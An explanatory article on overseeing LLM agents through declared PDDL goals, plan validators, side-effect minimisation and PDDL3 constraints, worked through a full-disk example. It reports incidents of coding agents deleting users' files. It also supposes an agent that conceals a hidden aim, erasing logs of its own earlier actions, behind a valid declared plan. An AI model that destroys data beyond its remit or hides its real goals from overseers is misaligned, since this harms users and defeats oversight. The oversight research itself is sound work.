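# Explicit Goal States and Checked Plans as a Way to Oversee LLM Agents

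## Goal states, plans and what an overseer needs to know

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Whoever poses the problem writes down what is true at the start, what each available action requires and changes, and what has to be true at the end. A program called a solver or planner then searches for a sequence that fits. The field is over sixty years old and developed partly through work on Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Its methods matter for safety because a second program can check that a plan reaches the goal before it is carried out. This is possible because the goal is a condition on the world written in a formal notation, and every action comes with a description of its effects.

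Agents built on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) mostly work without such descriptions. They take a request in ordinary language, choose one step at a time, and act on real files and accounts as they go. One proposal for overseeing them borrows from planning. The agent or its designer records a goal as a condition that must hold at the end, a solver or a language model produces a plan for reaching it, and a program or a person checks the plan before the agent carries it out. A goal recorded this way is called a declared goal, whether or not it drives what the agent does. The other source of information about an agent's intentions is the reasoning the model writes in free text while it works. The case for declared goals depends on their being easier to audit than that text.

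### States, actions and conditions

*Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2025) presents classical planning as the most basic form of the planning problem. A classical planning problem has an initial state, a set of possible actions and a set of desired goals. A state is a complete list of the facts that hold at one moment, among those that whoever wrote the problem chose to represent. An action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The preconditions and effects of all the actions form the action model. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds, with each action's preconditions met when the agent takes it.

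A goal specifies only some facts, unlike an initial state, which specifies them all. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) gives an early example. It describes the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program for planning a robot's movements, and writes the task "push a box to place b" as the formula ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), which means that some u is a box and is at b. Any box will do, and the formula doesn't specify where the robot stands afterwards or what else it moved on the way. People who write about agents call such a condition a goal state, although many states may satisfy it. Planning papers often use the term only for an individual state that satisfies the condition.

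*PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the first manual of the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), illustrates a drawback of this openness with a puzzle. A dictionary and a briefcase are at home, with a paycheck inside the briefcase. Somebody wants the dictionary and the briefcase at the office. Moving the briefcase also moves its contents. If the goal mentions only the dictionary and the briefcase, the shortest plan is to put the dictionary in the briefcase and take it to the office, which moves the paycheck too. The manual's goal also requires the paycheck to be at home, so a valid plan has to take it out first. Nothing else in the problem indicates that the paycheck should stay at home.

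### The STRIPS definition

The name STRIPS passed from the program to the notation, which is still the usual starting point. In the version that Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, use, a planning task is a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G⟩:

- F is a set of facts, each true or false at any moment.
- A is a set of actions.
- I ⊆ F is the initial state, the facts true at the start.
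- G ⊆ F is the goal, the facts that must be true at the end.

A state s is the set of facts true at a given time, and the goal holds in s exactly when G ⊆ s. Each action a has a cost c(a) and four sets of facts: those that must be true beforehand, PRE⁺(a), those that must be false beforehand, PRE⁻(a), those it makes true, ADD(a), and those it makes false, DEL(a). The action is applicable in s if PRE⁺(a) ⊆ s and PRE⁻(a) ∩ s = ∅. Applying it produces the state

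γ(s, a) = (s ∖ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a).

A sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ is a valid plan if, starting from s₀ = I, every aᵢ is applicable in sᵢ₋₁, with sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ), and G ⊆ sₙ. The plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no valid plan costs less.

The definition can be used directly to write a plan validator, a program that runs a plan through the action model. The validator starts from I, tests the first action's preconditions, computes the next state, repeats this for each remaining action, and then tests whether the goal holds. Katz and colleagues note that this takes polynomial time, which in practice means it stays fast as plans grow. Confirming that a plan is also optimal is a PSPACE-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in general.

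Nilsson and Fikes separated an operator, which transforms a description of the world during planning, from the corresponding routine, which moves the robot when executed. A validator needs only the operators, so it can reject a plan before any of it is executed. But its verdict may be wrong if the operators describe the routines' effects inaccurately.

Leaving a fact out of a task description also has a meaning, which depends on where the fact is missing. A fact missing from the initial state counts as false, a convention known as the closed-world assumption (*Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy*, 2026). A fact missing from an action's effects counts as unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes adopted that rule because an earlier system needed explicit statements about what each action left alone, for instance that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Both omissions are therefore claims about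 the world, and they can be wrong. A fact missing from the goal is allowed to end up either true or false.

### A disk with no free space

Suppose an agent must free space on a full disk. The disk holds three folders: logs (12 GB), old software builds (15 GB) and customer exports (30 GB). The customer exports have no other copy. The agent can delete a folder at a cost of 1 or archive it elsewhere at a cost of 5, and either action frees the folder's space. The goal is to have at least 20 GB free.

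Plain STRIPS has no way to represent a quantity such as free space. PDDL has had a stable way to do so since version 2.1, which Fox and Long designed for the 2002 planning competition (*PDDL2.1*, 2003). A PDDL task has two parts. The domain describes the types of objects and what the actions do, and the problem lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. PDDL puts the operator first, so `(>= (free-space) 20)` means that free space is at least 20. A question mark introduces a variable.

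```
(define (domain disk)
  (:requirements :strips :typing :fluents)
  (:types folder)
  (:predicates (on-disk ?f - folder) (archived ?f - folder))
  (:functions (size ?f - folder) (free-space) (total-cost))
  (:action delete
    :parameters (?f - folder)
    :precondition (on-disk ?f)
    :effect (and (not (on-disk ?f))
                 (increase (free-space) (size ?f))
                 (increase (total-cost) 1)))
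  (:action archive
    :parameters (?f - folder)
    :precondition (on-disk ?f)
    :effect (and (not (on-disk ?f)) (archived ?f)
                 (increase (free-space) (size ?f))
                 (increase (total-cost) 5))))

(define (problem make-room)
  (:domain disk)
  (:objects logs builds exports - folder)
  (:init (on-disk logs) (on-disk builds) (on-disk exports)
         (= (size logs) 12) (= (size builds) 15)
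         (= (size exports) 30)
         (= (free-space) 0) (= (total-cost) 0))
  (:goal (>= (free-space) 20))
  (:metric minimize (total-cost)))
```

The last line is a plan metric, the quantity a solver uses to rank the plans that reach the goal. Here is how some candidates compare.

| Plan | Free space at the end | Cost | Goal reached? | Customer exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete logs | 12 GB | 1 | no | on disk |
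| Delete builds | 15 GB | 1 | no | on disk |
| Delete exports | 30 GB | 1 | yes | lost |
| Delete logs, delete builds | 27 GB | 2 | yes | on disk |
| Archive exports | 30 GB | 5 | yes | in the archive |

The valid plan with the lowest cost deletes the customer exports. Doing nothing leaves 0 GB free, and every action costs at least 1. Three actions cost exactly 1, and of these only deleting the exports frees enough space. This is therefore the only optimal plan, and a correctly working solver that guarantees optimal plans must return it. Each folder can be on the disk, in the archive or gone, which gives 27 possible combinations. The goal holds in 22 of them, including nine in which the exports are gone.

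The reader of the story knows that the exports are irreplaceable, but the PDDL doesn't include that fact. In the solver's input, `exports` is only a label attached to the number 30. PDDL can express the missing fact. Its first designers wanted it to describe the "physics" of a domain without giving advice on how to search, and whether a second copy of a file exists is part of that physics. To keep the exports safe, somebody has to add the fact and also a constraint (a condition, apart from the goal itself, that must hold during or after the plan).

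The metric deserves as much attention from an overseer as the goal because, as Fox and Long point out, the same initial state and goal can have entirely different optimal plans under different metrics. With `(:metric minimize (free-space))`, a request to clear no more than necessary, the best plans remove the logs and the builds, because 27 GB is closer to 20 than 30 is. The exports are kept only because of their size. If they had taken up 25 GB, the best plans would have deleted them instead. A metric can even favour actions that have nothing to do with the goal. In one of Fox and Long's examples, vehicles have to reach certain cities and the metric rewards fuel in the tank, so a solver can improve its plan by adding refuelling stops that the journey does not need, and there is no best plan if the model sets no limit on the tanks.

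Classical planning also makes assumptions that do not hold on a real disk. Katz and colleagues list these as a known initial state, deterministic and instantaneous actions, full observability, goals that concern the final state, and a finite planning horizon. On a working server, other programs keep writing logs while the agent deletes them, and an archive job can fail halfway.

### Agents that act in a loop

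In September 2025, the developer Simon Willison defined an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which fits most current systems. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a web search or a command line. Willison considered specifying that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because in some systems one language model sets goals for others. In such a system, no human has written, or perhaps even read, the goal a given agent is working on.

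*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program around the model combines the user's request with instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the user gets a reply. Many of the calls change the machine, and the main product of a session is usually the changed files, which the final message describes.

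The basic agent loop ends when the LLM stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user, whereas a solver's search ends when the goal condition holds in its model of the world. The LLM can stop at any point and report that the disk now has enough room, and no part of the loop checks that report against the disk.

A model may write out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers or calls a tool. In the full-disk example, it might write that the exports folder is the largest and that removing it alone would free enough space. An overseer who read this in time could step in. But overseers can't always read the full text. Codex, for example, receives the model's reasoning from OpenAI's servers as a readable summary and an encrypted block, so the user sees only the summary. How reliably any such text reflects what produced the action has to be tested experimentally.

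Reading the record afterwards is a poor substitute, because some tool calls cannot be undone. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reported that a coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. No person can review commands at that rate. An overseer (the person responsible for the agent's actions, or a program acting for that person) therefore needs to know what the agent is about to bring about while there is still time to refuse. This is hard to tell from a single command, since the same deletion can be routine or disastrous depending on what the folder holds and what the deletion is for.

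A case from August 2026 resembles the disk example. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a script to clean up the junk that agents left in a temporary folder. Claude started a safety review of the script and, while testing the deletion safeguards, deleted Guillemot's entire data folder and a week's work. The deletion freed 700 GB, so it would have met a goal that specified only free space.

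### Four tests for a declared goal

How much a declared goal is worth to an overseer depends on four questions:

1. Does the record state everything wanted and everything forbidden?
2. Can a machine check it?
3. Does it bind what the agent does?
4. Is it true of what drives the agent?

In the disk example, the goal of 20 GB free is incomplete, because whoever wrote it also wanted the exports to survive and the record omits this. Complete goals are hard to write because people leave out what they take for granted. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported on an agent that also destroyed a year of lecture notes, and hardly anyone who wants pages renumbered would think to add that the notes should be kept. A chain of thought can be more complete, because the model may mention the exports' value even if nobody has defined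 a predicate for it.

A program can easily check the goal. A validator adds 30 to 0, compares the result with 20 and reports success, and it would do the same on every run. "Free up a sensible amount of space" would give a program nothing to compute, and the same is true of most of what a model writes while it reasons. However, any error in the action model carries over to the check. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to a kind of link that makes one folder appear inside another. An action model that assumes deletion affects only the named folder is wrong wherever such a link exists, and a validator using that model would approve the plan.

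A record binds the agent only if the software around the agent enforces it. Codex has a built-in tool called `update_plan`, which lets the model write down a plan and an explanation. It also has a tool that runs shell commands, and nothing in the loop that Bolin describes compares those commands with the plan. A model could therefore record a plan to delete the logs and the builds, and then run a command that deletes the exports. Even a PDDL plan from the best solver is no more binding if the executor, the component that carries out the plan, is a language model with the same free access to the shell.

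There is little reason to doubt that a classical solver's declared goal is its real one. The goal is part of its input, as Pozanco and colleagues describe the traditional set-up, and the search has no other goal. We don't have that assurance with an LLM agent, because its behaviour comes from its training and everything in its prompt, and a declared goal is only one more piece of text alongside these. For example, an agent might actually want to delete the logs because they record something it did earlier. It could still declare the goal of 20 GB free and submit the plan that deletes the logs and the builds. That plan is valid, has a plan cost of 2 and spares the customer exports, and the agent can carry it out exactly as submitted.

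## Writing the goal so that it says what was asked

Users make requests in ordinary language, but a validator needs a formal condition, so someone has to translate the request. A person can write the PDDL by hand, but Rosa, Santos and colleagues note in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* that this takes substantial expertise, which most users don't have. An LLM can write it in seconds, but the overseer then depends on the model's reading of the request. Having an LLM write the goal and a person check it seems most practical, because reading a condition such as `(>= (free-space) 20)` for a request to clear disk space is far easier than writing the PDDL file that contains it. This works only if the person can recognise wrong goals, including those that pass every automatic test.

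In most research on this step, researchers supply the domain and the LLM writes the whole problem file, including the initial state and the goal. Accuracy figures therefore usually describe whole files, so a file with a correct goal can count as wrong because of a mistake in its initial state.

### Parsing, solving and meaning

Suppose the user asks for at least 20 GB of free space on the full disk. An LLM might write any of these goals.

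| Goal | In words | Parses? | Has a plan? | What the user asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(>= (free-space) 20)` | at least 20 GB is free | yes | yes | yes |
| `(= (free-space) 20)` | exactly 20 GB is free | yes | no | no |
| `(and (not (on-disk exports)) (not (archived exports)))` | the exports are deleted | yes | yes | no |

(The last goal contains negations, so the domain's list of requirements also needs `:negative-preconditions`.)

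Deleting folders can free 0, 12, 15, 27, 30, 42, 45 or 57 GB. None of these is 20, so a solver that searches every combination will report that the second goal has no plan, and somebody will look for the mistake. But if the builds took up 8 GB instead of 15, deleting them and the logs would free exactly 20 GB. The solver would return that plan, and the mistake would go unnoticed.

The third goal is harder to catch because its optimal plan, deleting the exports, is also the optimal plan for the correct goal. A validator that tests this plan against the correct goal will therefore approve it. If somebody later adds a rule that the exports must survive, the correct goal can still be reached by deleting the logs and the builds, but the wrong goal cannot be reached at all. Until then, the only way to find the error is to compare the goal with the request.

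Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, call the three standards parseable, solvable and correct. Earlier studies often scored translations by whether a solver could find a valid plan. Zuo and colleagues objected that an LLM can write a solvable problem that is unrelated to the user's instructions.

### How Planetarium compares two problems

Zuo and colleagues score thousands of translations by comparing each one with a reference problem known to be correct. Comparing the text would not work, because the same goal can be written in many ways. Suppose there are three blocks, and the goal is to have a on b and b on c. The goal could also state that c is on the table, that nothing is on a and that the robot's arm is empty. Adding these facts doesn't change the task, because they hold whenever the first two do.

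Their definition of equivalence looks past the wording. Two problems with the same domain are equivalent if some one-to-one mapping f between their facts does all of the following:

- f turns the first initial state into the second;
- f turns the set of states where the first goal holds, {s : G ⊆ s}, into the set where the second goal holds;
- f also matches up the possible states and the actions.

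By this standard the correct disk goal and the exports-deleted goal are clearly different, since one holds in 22 states and the other in nine. (Planetarium itself covers only the STRIPS part of PDDL, so it couldn't take a problem with quantities like this one.)

Listing every state soon becomes impractical, so the algorithm works with graphs:

1. It draws one graph for the initial state and one for the goal. Each object is a node and so is each fact, and labelled edges connect a fact to the objects it mentions.
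2. It adds to each goal graph every fact that must hold in all reachable states where the goal holds. In the blocks example, this makes the short and long versions identical.
3. It joins each problem's two graphs and tests whether the results are isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one matching of nodes preserves every edge and label.

Some requests, such as one for a tower of any three blocks, leave the choice of objects open. For these, the algorithm compares the initial graphs and the goal graphs separately, so it accepts any choice of blocks.

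Zuo and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under their definition. Its second step needs hand-written rules for each domain, which is one reason the benchmark covers only three: Blocks World, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) and a simplified Floor Tile (robots paint tiles). An overseer could not use the algorithm on a new request, because it needs a correct PDDL problem to compare against. But the algorithm does measure how good a translator is, which helps an overseer decide how much to check the translator's output.

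The dataset pairs 145,918 PDDL problems with English descriptions. Some descriptions are explicit, giving the position of every block, and others are abstract, such as a request to put all the blocks in one tower. The models received a description and the domain. With no worked examples, GPT-4o wrote problems that parsed in 96.1% of cases and had a plan in 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. The best result, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, after further training on the task.

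Some of these failures were not misunderstandings of the request. The models often declared types for their objects when the domain had none, apparently because they had seen typed versions of the same domains in training. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues did not count this mistake. But abstract descriptions were particularly hard for the models, and people's requests to agents tend to be abstract.

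### Why the newer scores are higher

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites semantic correctness of 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe. Both figures come from one benchmark, Planetarium, and are the scores given above for GPT-4o and the fine-tuned Gemma. Those models date from 2024, and current models do much better.

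Rosa and colleagues show this most directly, because they used Planetarium's own problems and equivalence test. They gave each of three models about 60 problems, along with the domain, and allowed up to three attempts. They also tried 60 problems with numbers or durations, adapted from the 2002 planning competition. For these, they accepted a translation if it parsed, fitted the domain, had a plan that a validator approved, and passed a check by a second LLM acting as a critic. The ranges below cover runs without and with a worked example.

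| Model | Planetarium problems: equivalent to the reference | Numeric and timed problems: accepted | Numeric and timed problems: same as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27–42% | 50–73% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93–98% | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 93–100% | 22–25% |

The test in the last column is much stricter than equivalence. A translation passes only if its objects, initial facts, goal and metric all match the reference file, except for object names. On the Planetarium problems without a worked example, only 77% of Opus 4.7's translations passed, although all of them were equivalent to the reference. Many of the mismatches in the numeric problems may also be harmless.

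In one problem, the user wanted a rover to collect a soil sample and recharge as few times as possible. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the right goal but left out the metric to minimize recharges, and the critic accepted the result. A person who checks only the goal line would miss this error.

The highest scores on a large set of problems come from Saraiva and Kirste, in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*. They tested two open models, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-OSS, on 2,550 problems from the standard domains Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers. In each domain, between 98% and 100% of the translations matched the reference exactly, apart from object names. Qwen got six problems wrong in total, and GPT-OSS got 15 wrong.

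These models had a lot of help. The domain was correct, and the descriptions, which were produced from templates, gave the starting situation and the goal in full. The models built each problem through tool calls such as `declare_object` and `declare_goal` instead of writing PDDL, and a planning library rejected any call that conflicted with the domain, for instance by mentioning an undeclared object. The models also had to check their work against the description before solving, but this turned a wrong translation into a right one in only 2.7% of runs.

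The tools helped, but they explain only a small part of the gap between these scores and Planetarium's. When the same two models wrote ordinary PDDL, with the self-check but without the library, they were wrong in 5.5% and 7.1% of cases. Most of the improvement since 2024 probably comes from better models and, in this test, from descriptions that left little to interpret. The library also has no access to the request. It would reject a goal about a folder that doesn't exist but accept the goal of deleting the exports, because that folder and both predicates are in the PDDL.

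Most of the 21 remaining wrong translations had missing or extra facts in the initial state. An agent clearing a disk may not need an LLM for that part, since an ordinary program can read the folders and their sizes from the file system. Seven of the 21 still led to plans that were valid for the correct problem, as the exports-deleted goal does, so counting valid plans would have overstated how many translations were correct.

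Current models can translate a complete, explicit description into PDDL for a familiar domain with very few errors. It is much less clear how well they handle the requests people actually make. Saraiva and Kirste say their method still needs testing on real user language, with its ambiguities and omissions, and Rosa and colleagues describe much of the text in their own benchmark as close in structure to the PDDL that models should produce from it.

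### What solver feedback can repair

A common remedy is to return error messages to the LLM and let it try again. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example from a delivery domain. The LLM declares the package, the truck and the destination, but forgets to state that two locations are connected. The file parses, yet the truck can't move, so the solver finds no plan. Its feedback points to the missing connection, and the LLM adds it. If the LLM had written the wrong destination, the solver would have found a plan for delivering the package there and reported no error.

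Jiang and colleagues used NL-PDDL-Bench, their collection of about 460,000 solvable problems from 13 domains, to measure the effect of feedback. A program generated the problem descriptions from the PDDL. They tested small models before and after training on the task. For each translation, they computed the overlap between its facts (A) and those of the reference (B) as |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

| Model and setting | Parses | Has a plan, if it parses | Overlap with the reference |
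|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 76.3% | 9.7% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 85.7% | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained, with feedback | 84.9% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, trained | 66.9% | 29.7% | 29.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, trained, with feedback | 79.0% | 37.6% | 31.5% |

Training on the task made Llama far better on all three measures, and feedback then added almost nothing. Training made GPT-OSS 20B worse. Feedback restored its share of solvable problems but brought its facts only slightly closer to the reference. Even a high overlap with the reference facts is weak evidence that the goal is right. The disk problem has eight initial facts and one goal. If an LLM copied the initial facts correctly but wrote "exactly 20 GB" as the goal, its version and the reference would share eight of ten distinct facts, an overlap of 80%.

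Rosa and colleagues found a similar gap between acceptance and accuracy, including in a recent model, GPT-5.5. On the numeric and timed problems without a worked example, repair raised GPT-5.5's acceptance rate from 87% to 98%, but the share of translations that matched the reference stayed at 7%. In three other domains, repair raised GPT-4.1-mini's acceptance rate by less than two points and lowered the share of translations that matched under the strict test from 67% to 57%.

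The same thing happens when LLMs write the domain. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu compared three ways of doing this with nine models and about 100 domains. Three rounds of correction raised the average share of domains that parsed from 32–65%, depending on the method, to 87–93%. But the preconditions in the corrected domains scored only 57 to 64 out of 100 for agreement with the reference. One likely reason is that the models received the faulty PDDL and the error message during correction, but not the original description, so they could change the meaning while fixing the syntax. Tantakoun and colleagues also report that "semantic" errors often survived correction, but they mean problems such as an argument of the wrong type, which a program can detect.

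Feedback is still worth having, because a file that doesn't parse is useless. *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a dozen pipelines in which open models wrote both the domain and the problem. A pipeline with two rounds of revision produced the most correct plans in six of eight combinations of model and domain. A plan counted as correct if it worked in the correct problem, so this test too would pass the exports-deleted goal.

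A second LLM could in principle catch errors that the solver can't, because it can read the request, but the evidence for this is poor so far. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their GPT-4.1-mini critic's verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13. The critic had accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones. Tantakoun and colleagues had an LLM review each action in a domain, and its suggestions often made the domain worse, frequently by removing predicates that the action needed. A current model may well be a better critic than the older ones used in these tests, but it will still approve a mistake if it misreads the request in the same way as the translator.

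### Asking the user and reading the goal back

The user knows best what the request meant, so the remaining remedies involve asking them. For example, "free up 20 GB" could mean 20 GB free in total or 20 GB more than there is now, and the agent could find out which with one question. On the full disk, both readings mean the same thing. If 5 GB were already free, deleting the builds would bring the total to 20 GB, which satisfies the first reading but falls 5 GB short of the second.

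Dantas and colleagues discuss two systems that ask clarifying questions, NL2Spec and ClarifySTL. Both translate requirements into temporal logic, a notation for conditions on the order and timing of events. The review concludes that clarification reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. The LLM also has to notice an ambiguity before it can ask about it. Some systems don't ask. In La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues' *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), LLM agents resolve ambiguities in the request themselves, with no human involved at any stage. This is convenient, but the user may never learn that the request could be read another way.

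Back-translation turns the finished goal into a sentence for the user to confirm, so nobody has to notice an ambiguity first. The exports-deleted goal would become "At the end, the customer exports are neither on the disk nor in the archive", and a user who had only asked for free space would object. An LLM could write this sentence, but it might describe the user's request instead of the PDDL goal, especially if it has seen the request. A program with fixed templates avoids that risk. Jiang and colleagues already generate their benchmark descriptions from PDDL this way, and the same method would work for goals if whoever writes the domain also writes a sentence pattern for each predicate and quantity.

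La Malfa and colleagues translate the final plan back into ordinary language, but not the goal. In the disk example, the user would read that the agent is about to delete the exports. But the correct goal and the exports-deleted goal lead to the same optimal plan, so the user couldn't tell whether the LLM had misread the request and the goal needed replacing, or the goal was right and a constraint needed adding. Rosa and colleagues suggest explaining the PDDL to the user and revising it through dialogue, but they leave this to future work, so they have no figures on how many wrong goals people would catch.

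Reading the goal back also can't reveal a wish that the user never expressed. The correct disk goal would be read back as "At the end, at least 20 GB is free", and the user would confirm it, although it allows the agent to delete the exports.

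## Stating what must not change and what each tool does

The goal of 20 GB free correctly translates the user's request, but the optimal plan for that goal still destroys the customer exports. A solver can't determine which omissions from the goal were deliberate, so the overseer also needs a statement of what must not change and an action model accurate enough to show when a plan would change it.

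### The dont-disturb and restore conditions

Planning researchers described this problem long before LLMs. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) imagines a "softbot", or software robot, whose user wants disk utilization below 90%. It succeeds, but deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files without backing them up to tape. The paper proposes two kinds of condition that a user could state once and that would apply to all later tasks.

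A `dont-disturb` condition concerns damage the agent must never cause. For the softbot, it could be

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)),

which means that every f is on tape or is still a file. Suppose a plan passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. It satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every way of filling in the variables of C, whenever C holds in s₀ it also holds in each of s₁ to sₙ. The agent answers only for new damage, so it needn't recover a file that was already missing when it started. Nor can a set of these conditions ever be contradictory, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Ordinary rules of the form "C must be true" can contradict each other, and Weld and Etzioni note that no general algorithm can decide whether they do.

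A `restore` condition lets C become false temporarily, as long as C is true again at the end. For example, an agent that unpacks compressed files to search them has to compress them again. A user's request overrides a `restore` condition but not a `dont-disturb` condition, so an agent asked to free space should refuse if the only way is to delete valuable files.

To find a safe plan, the planner compares each effect of a new action with each `dont-disturb` condition before adding the action. If they conflict, it has four options:

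- **Disavow:** the effect is already true in the initial state, so the action does no new damage.
- **Confront:** the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, and the planner makes sure they don't arise.
- **Evade:** the planner satisfies the condition in another way.
- **Refuse:** the planner leaves the action out and looks for another.

For the command `rm paper.tex`, the first two options fail because the file exists and `rm` always removes it. The planner can copy the file to tape or leave out the deletion.

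Planning for `restore` conditions is less reliable. The planner first finds a safe plan and then adds steps to clean up. If it chose an action whose effects can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the clean-up fails, even if another action would have left nothing to clean up. Weld and Etzioni didn't run into this in the cases they investigated, and they point out that most actions in software are reversible.

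### Minimizing side effects

Somebody has to think of each of these conditions in advance. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) looked for methods that need less foresight. They define a side effect as any change a plan makes that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. Their simplest method is to find the plan that changes the fewest facts outside the goal. They call this a fluent-preserving plan, where a fluent is a fact that can change.

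On the full disk, this method picks the worst plan, deleting the exports, because that changes only one fact, `(on-disk exports)`. Deleting the logs and the builds changes two facts, and so does archiving the exports, which takes them off the disk and puts them in the archive. (Quantities such as free space don't count.) The method weights every fact equally, and the number of facts depends on how somebody happened to divide the disk into folders.

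Klassen and colleagues therefore also measure what a plan prevents other agents from doing. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. Given a weighted list of possible future goals, the planner minimizes the total weight of the goals its plan makes unreachable. Suppose coworkers may later want to send a customer an export, look up an old log entry or reinstall an old build, and each can work from the disk or the archive.

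| Plan | Facts changed | Later tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Delete exports | 1 | 1 |
| Delete logs, delete builds | 2 | 2 |
| Archive exports | 2 | 0 |

With equal weights, deleting the exports is still better than deleting the logs and the builds. Archiving blocks nothing, so the planner would archive something regardless of what that costs. If the list contained only the task of sending exports, deleting the logs and the builds would do as well as archiving. The planner's choice therefore depends on who writes the list and sets the weights.

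A plan can also disrupt an agent while the agent's goal remains achievable. If a nightly script reads the exports from the disk, archiving them breaks the script, although someone could still fetch the files. Klassen and colleagues call this a policy side effect and minimize it separately.

In one test, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every cell it crosses. The oil can keep a beaver and a raccoon from reaching three goals, but the truck can clean up to three cells. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts outside the goal and blocked all three animal goals. The fluent-preserving plan changed 13 facts but still blocked all three. The goal-preserving plan blocked only one, but it took 38 seconds to find, compared with half a second for the ordinary plan. Across 12 small problems, planning to avoid side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning.

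Listing a plan's side effects may help an overseer more than minimizing their number. A validator already computes the initial and final states, so it can print every changed fact that the goal doesn't mention. For the easiest disk plan, the only entry is that the exports are no longer on the disk. The overseer can object to that change even if they hadn't foreseen it.

### Writing the rule in PDDL3 and temporal logic

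Once someone has decided that customer data must survive, PDDL can express the rule. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, added trajectory constraints, which apply to the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. They suggest putting safety conditions, legal requirements and operating procedures in the domain file, where a constraint covers every task, rather than in the problem file, where it covers only one.

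The disk domain needs a new predicate, `(customer-data ?f - folder)`, and the following block. The initial state also needs the fact `(customer-data exports)`, and the requirements list needs `:adl` and `:constraints`.

```
(:constraints
  (always (forall (?f - folder)
    (imply (customer-data ?f)
           (or (on-disk ?f) (archived ?f))))))
```

The constraint means that every customer file must exist on disk or in the archive at all times. Deleting the exports reaches the goal but breaks this rule in the next state, so that plan is no longer valid. The other two plans of cost 1 free too little space. A useful plan of cost 2 has to delete two folders, and the only pair that doesn't include the exports is the logs and the builds, so deleting those is now the best plan. Of the 22 combinations that satisfy the goal, 13 also satisfy the constraint.

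The same rule has a standard form in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of states: G(on-disk(exports) ∨ archived(exports)). Three PDDL3 operators translate into LTL as follows.

| PDDL3 | LTL | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `(always φ)` | G φ | φ holds in every state |
| `(sometime φ)` | F φ | φ holds in at least one state |
| `(sometime-before φ ψ)` | (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ) W (ψ ∧ ¬φ) | whenever φ holds, ψ has held earlier |

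W stands for "weak until", which means the left side holds until the right side does, or forever if the right side never does. PDDL3 fits an ordinary goal into the same scheme by treating it as a condition on the last state.

The constraint `(sometime-before (not (on-disk exports)) (archived exports))` ensures that a backup exists before a deletion by requiring the exports to be in the archive before they leave the disk. The domain's `archive` action breaks this rule because it adds the exports to the archive and removes them from the disk in one step, so no state contains both copies. The domain's maintainer would have to split it into separate copy and delete actions.

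`always` is stricter than `dont-disturb` in that it also applies to the initial state. If the problem listed a customer folder that somebody lost last year, the constraint would be false from the start and no plan would be valid. The remedy is to mark something as customer data only if it exists when the task begins.

PDDL3 also has soft constraints, called preferences, which a plan may violate for a penalty. Suppose the rule about customer data is a preference, and breaking it adds 3 to the plan's score, which the solver minimizes. Deleting the exports then scores 4, so the solver still selects the plan that deletes the logs and the builds, which scores 2. But if the logs and the builds took up only 5 GB each, the choice would be between deleting the exports, which scores 4, and archiving them, which scores 5. The solver would select deletion, so a rule that protects irreplaceable data needs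 to be a hard constraint.

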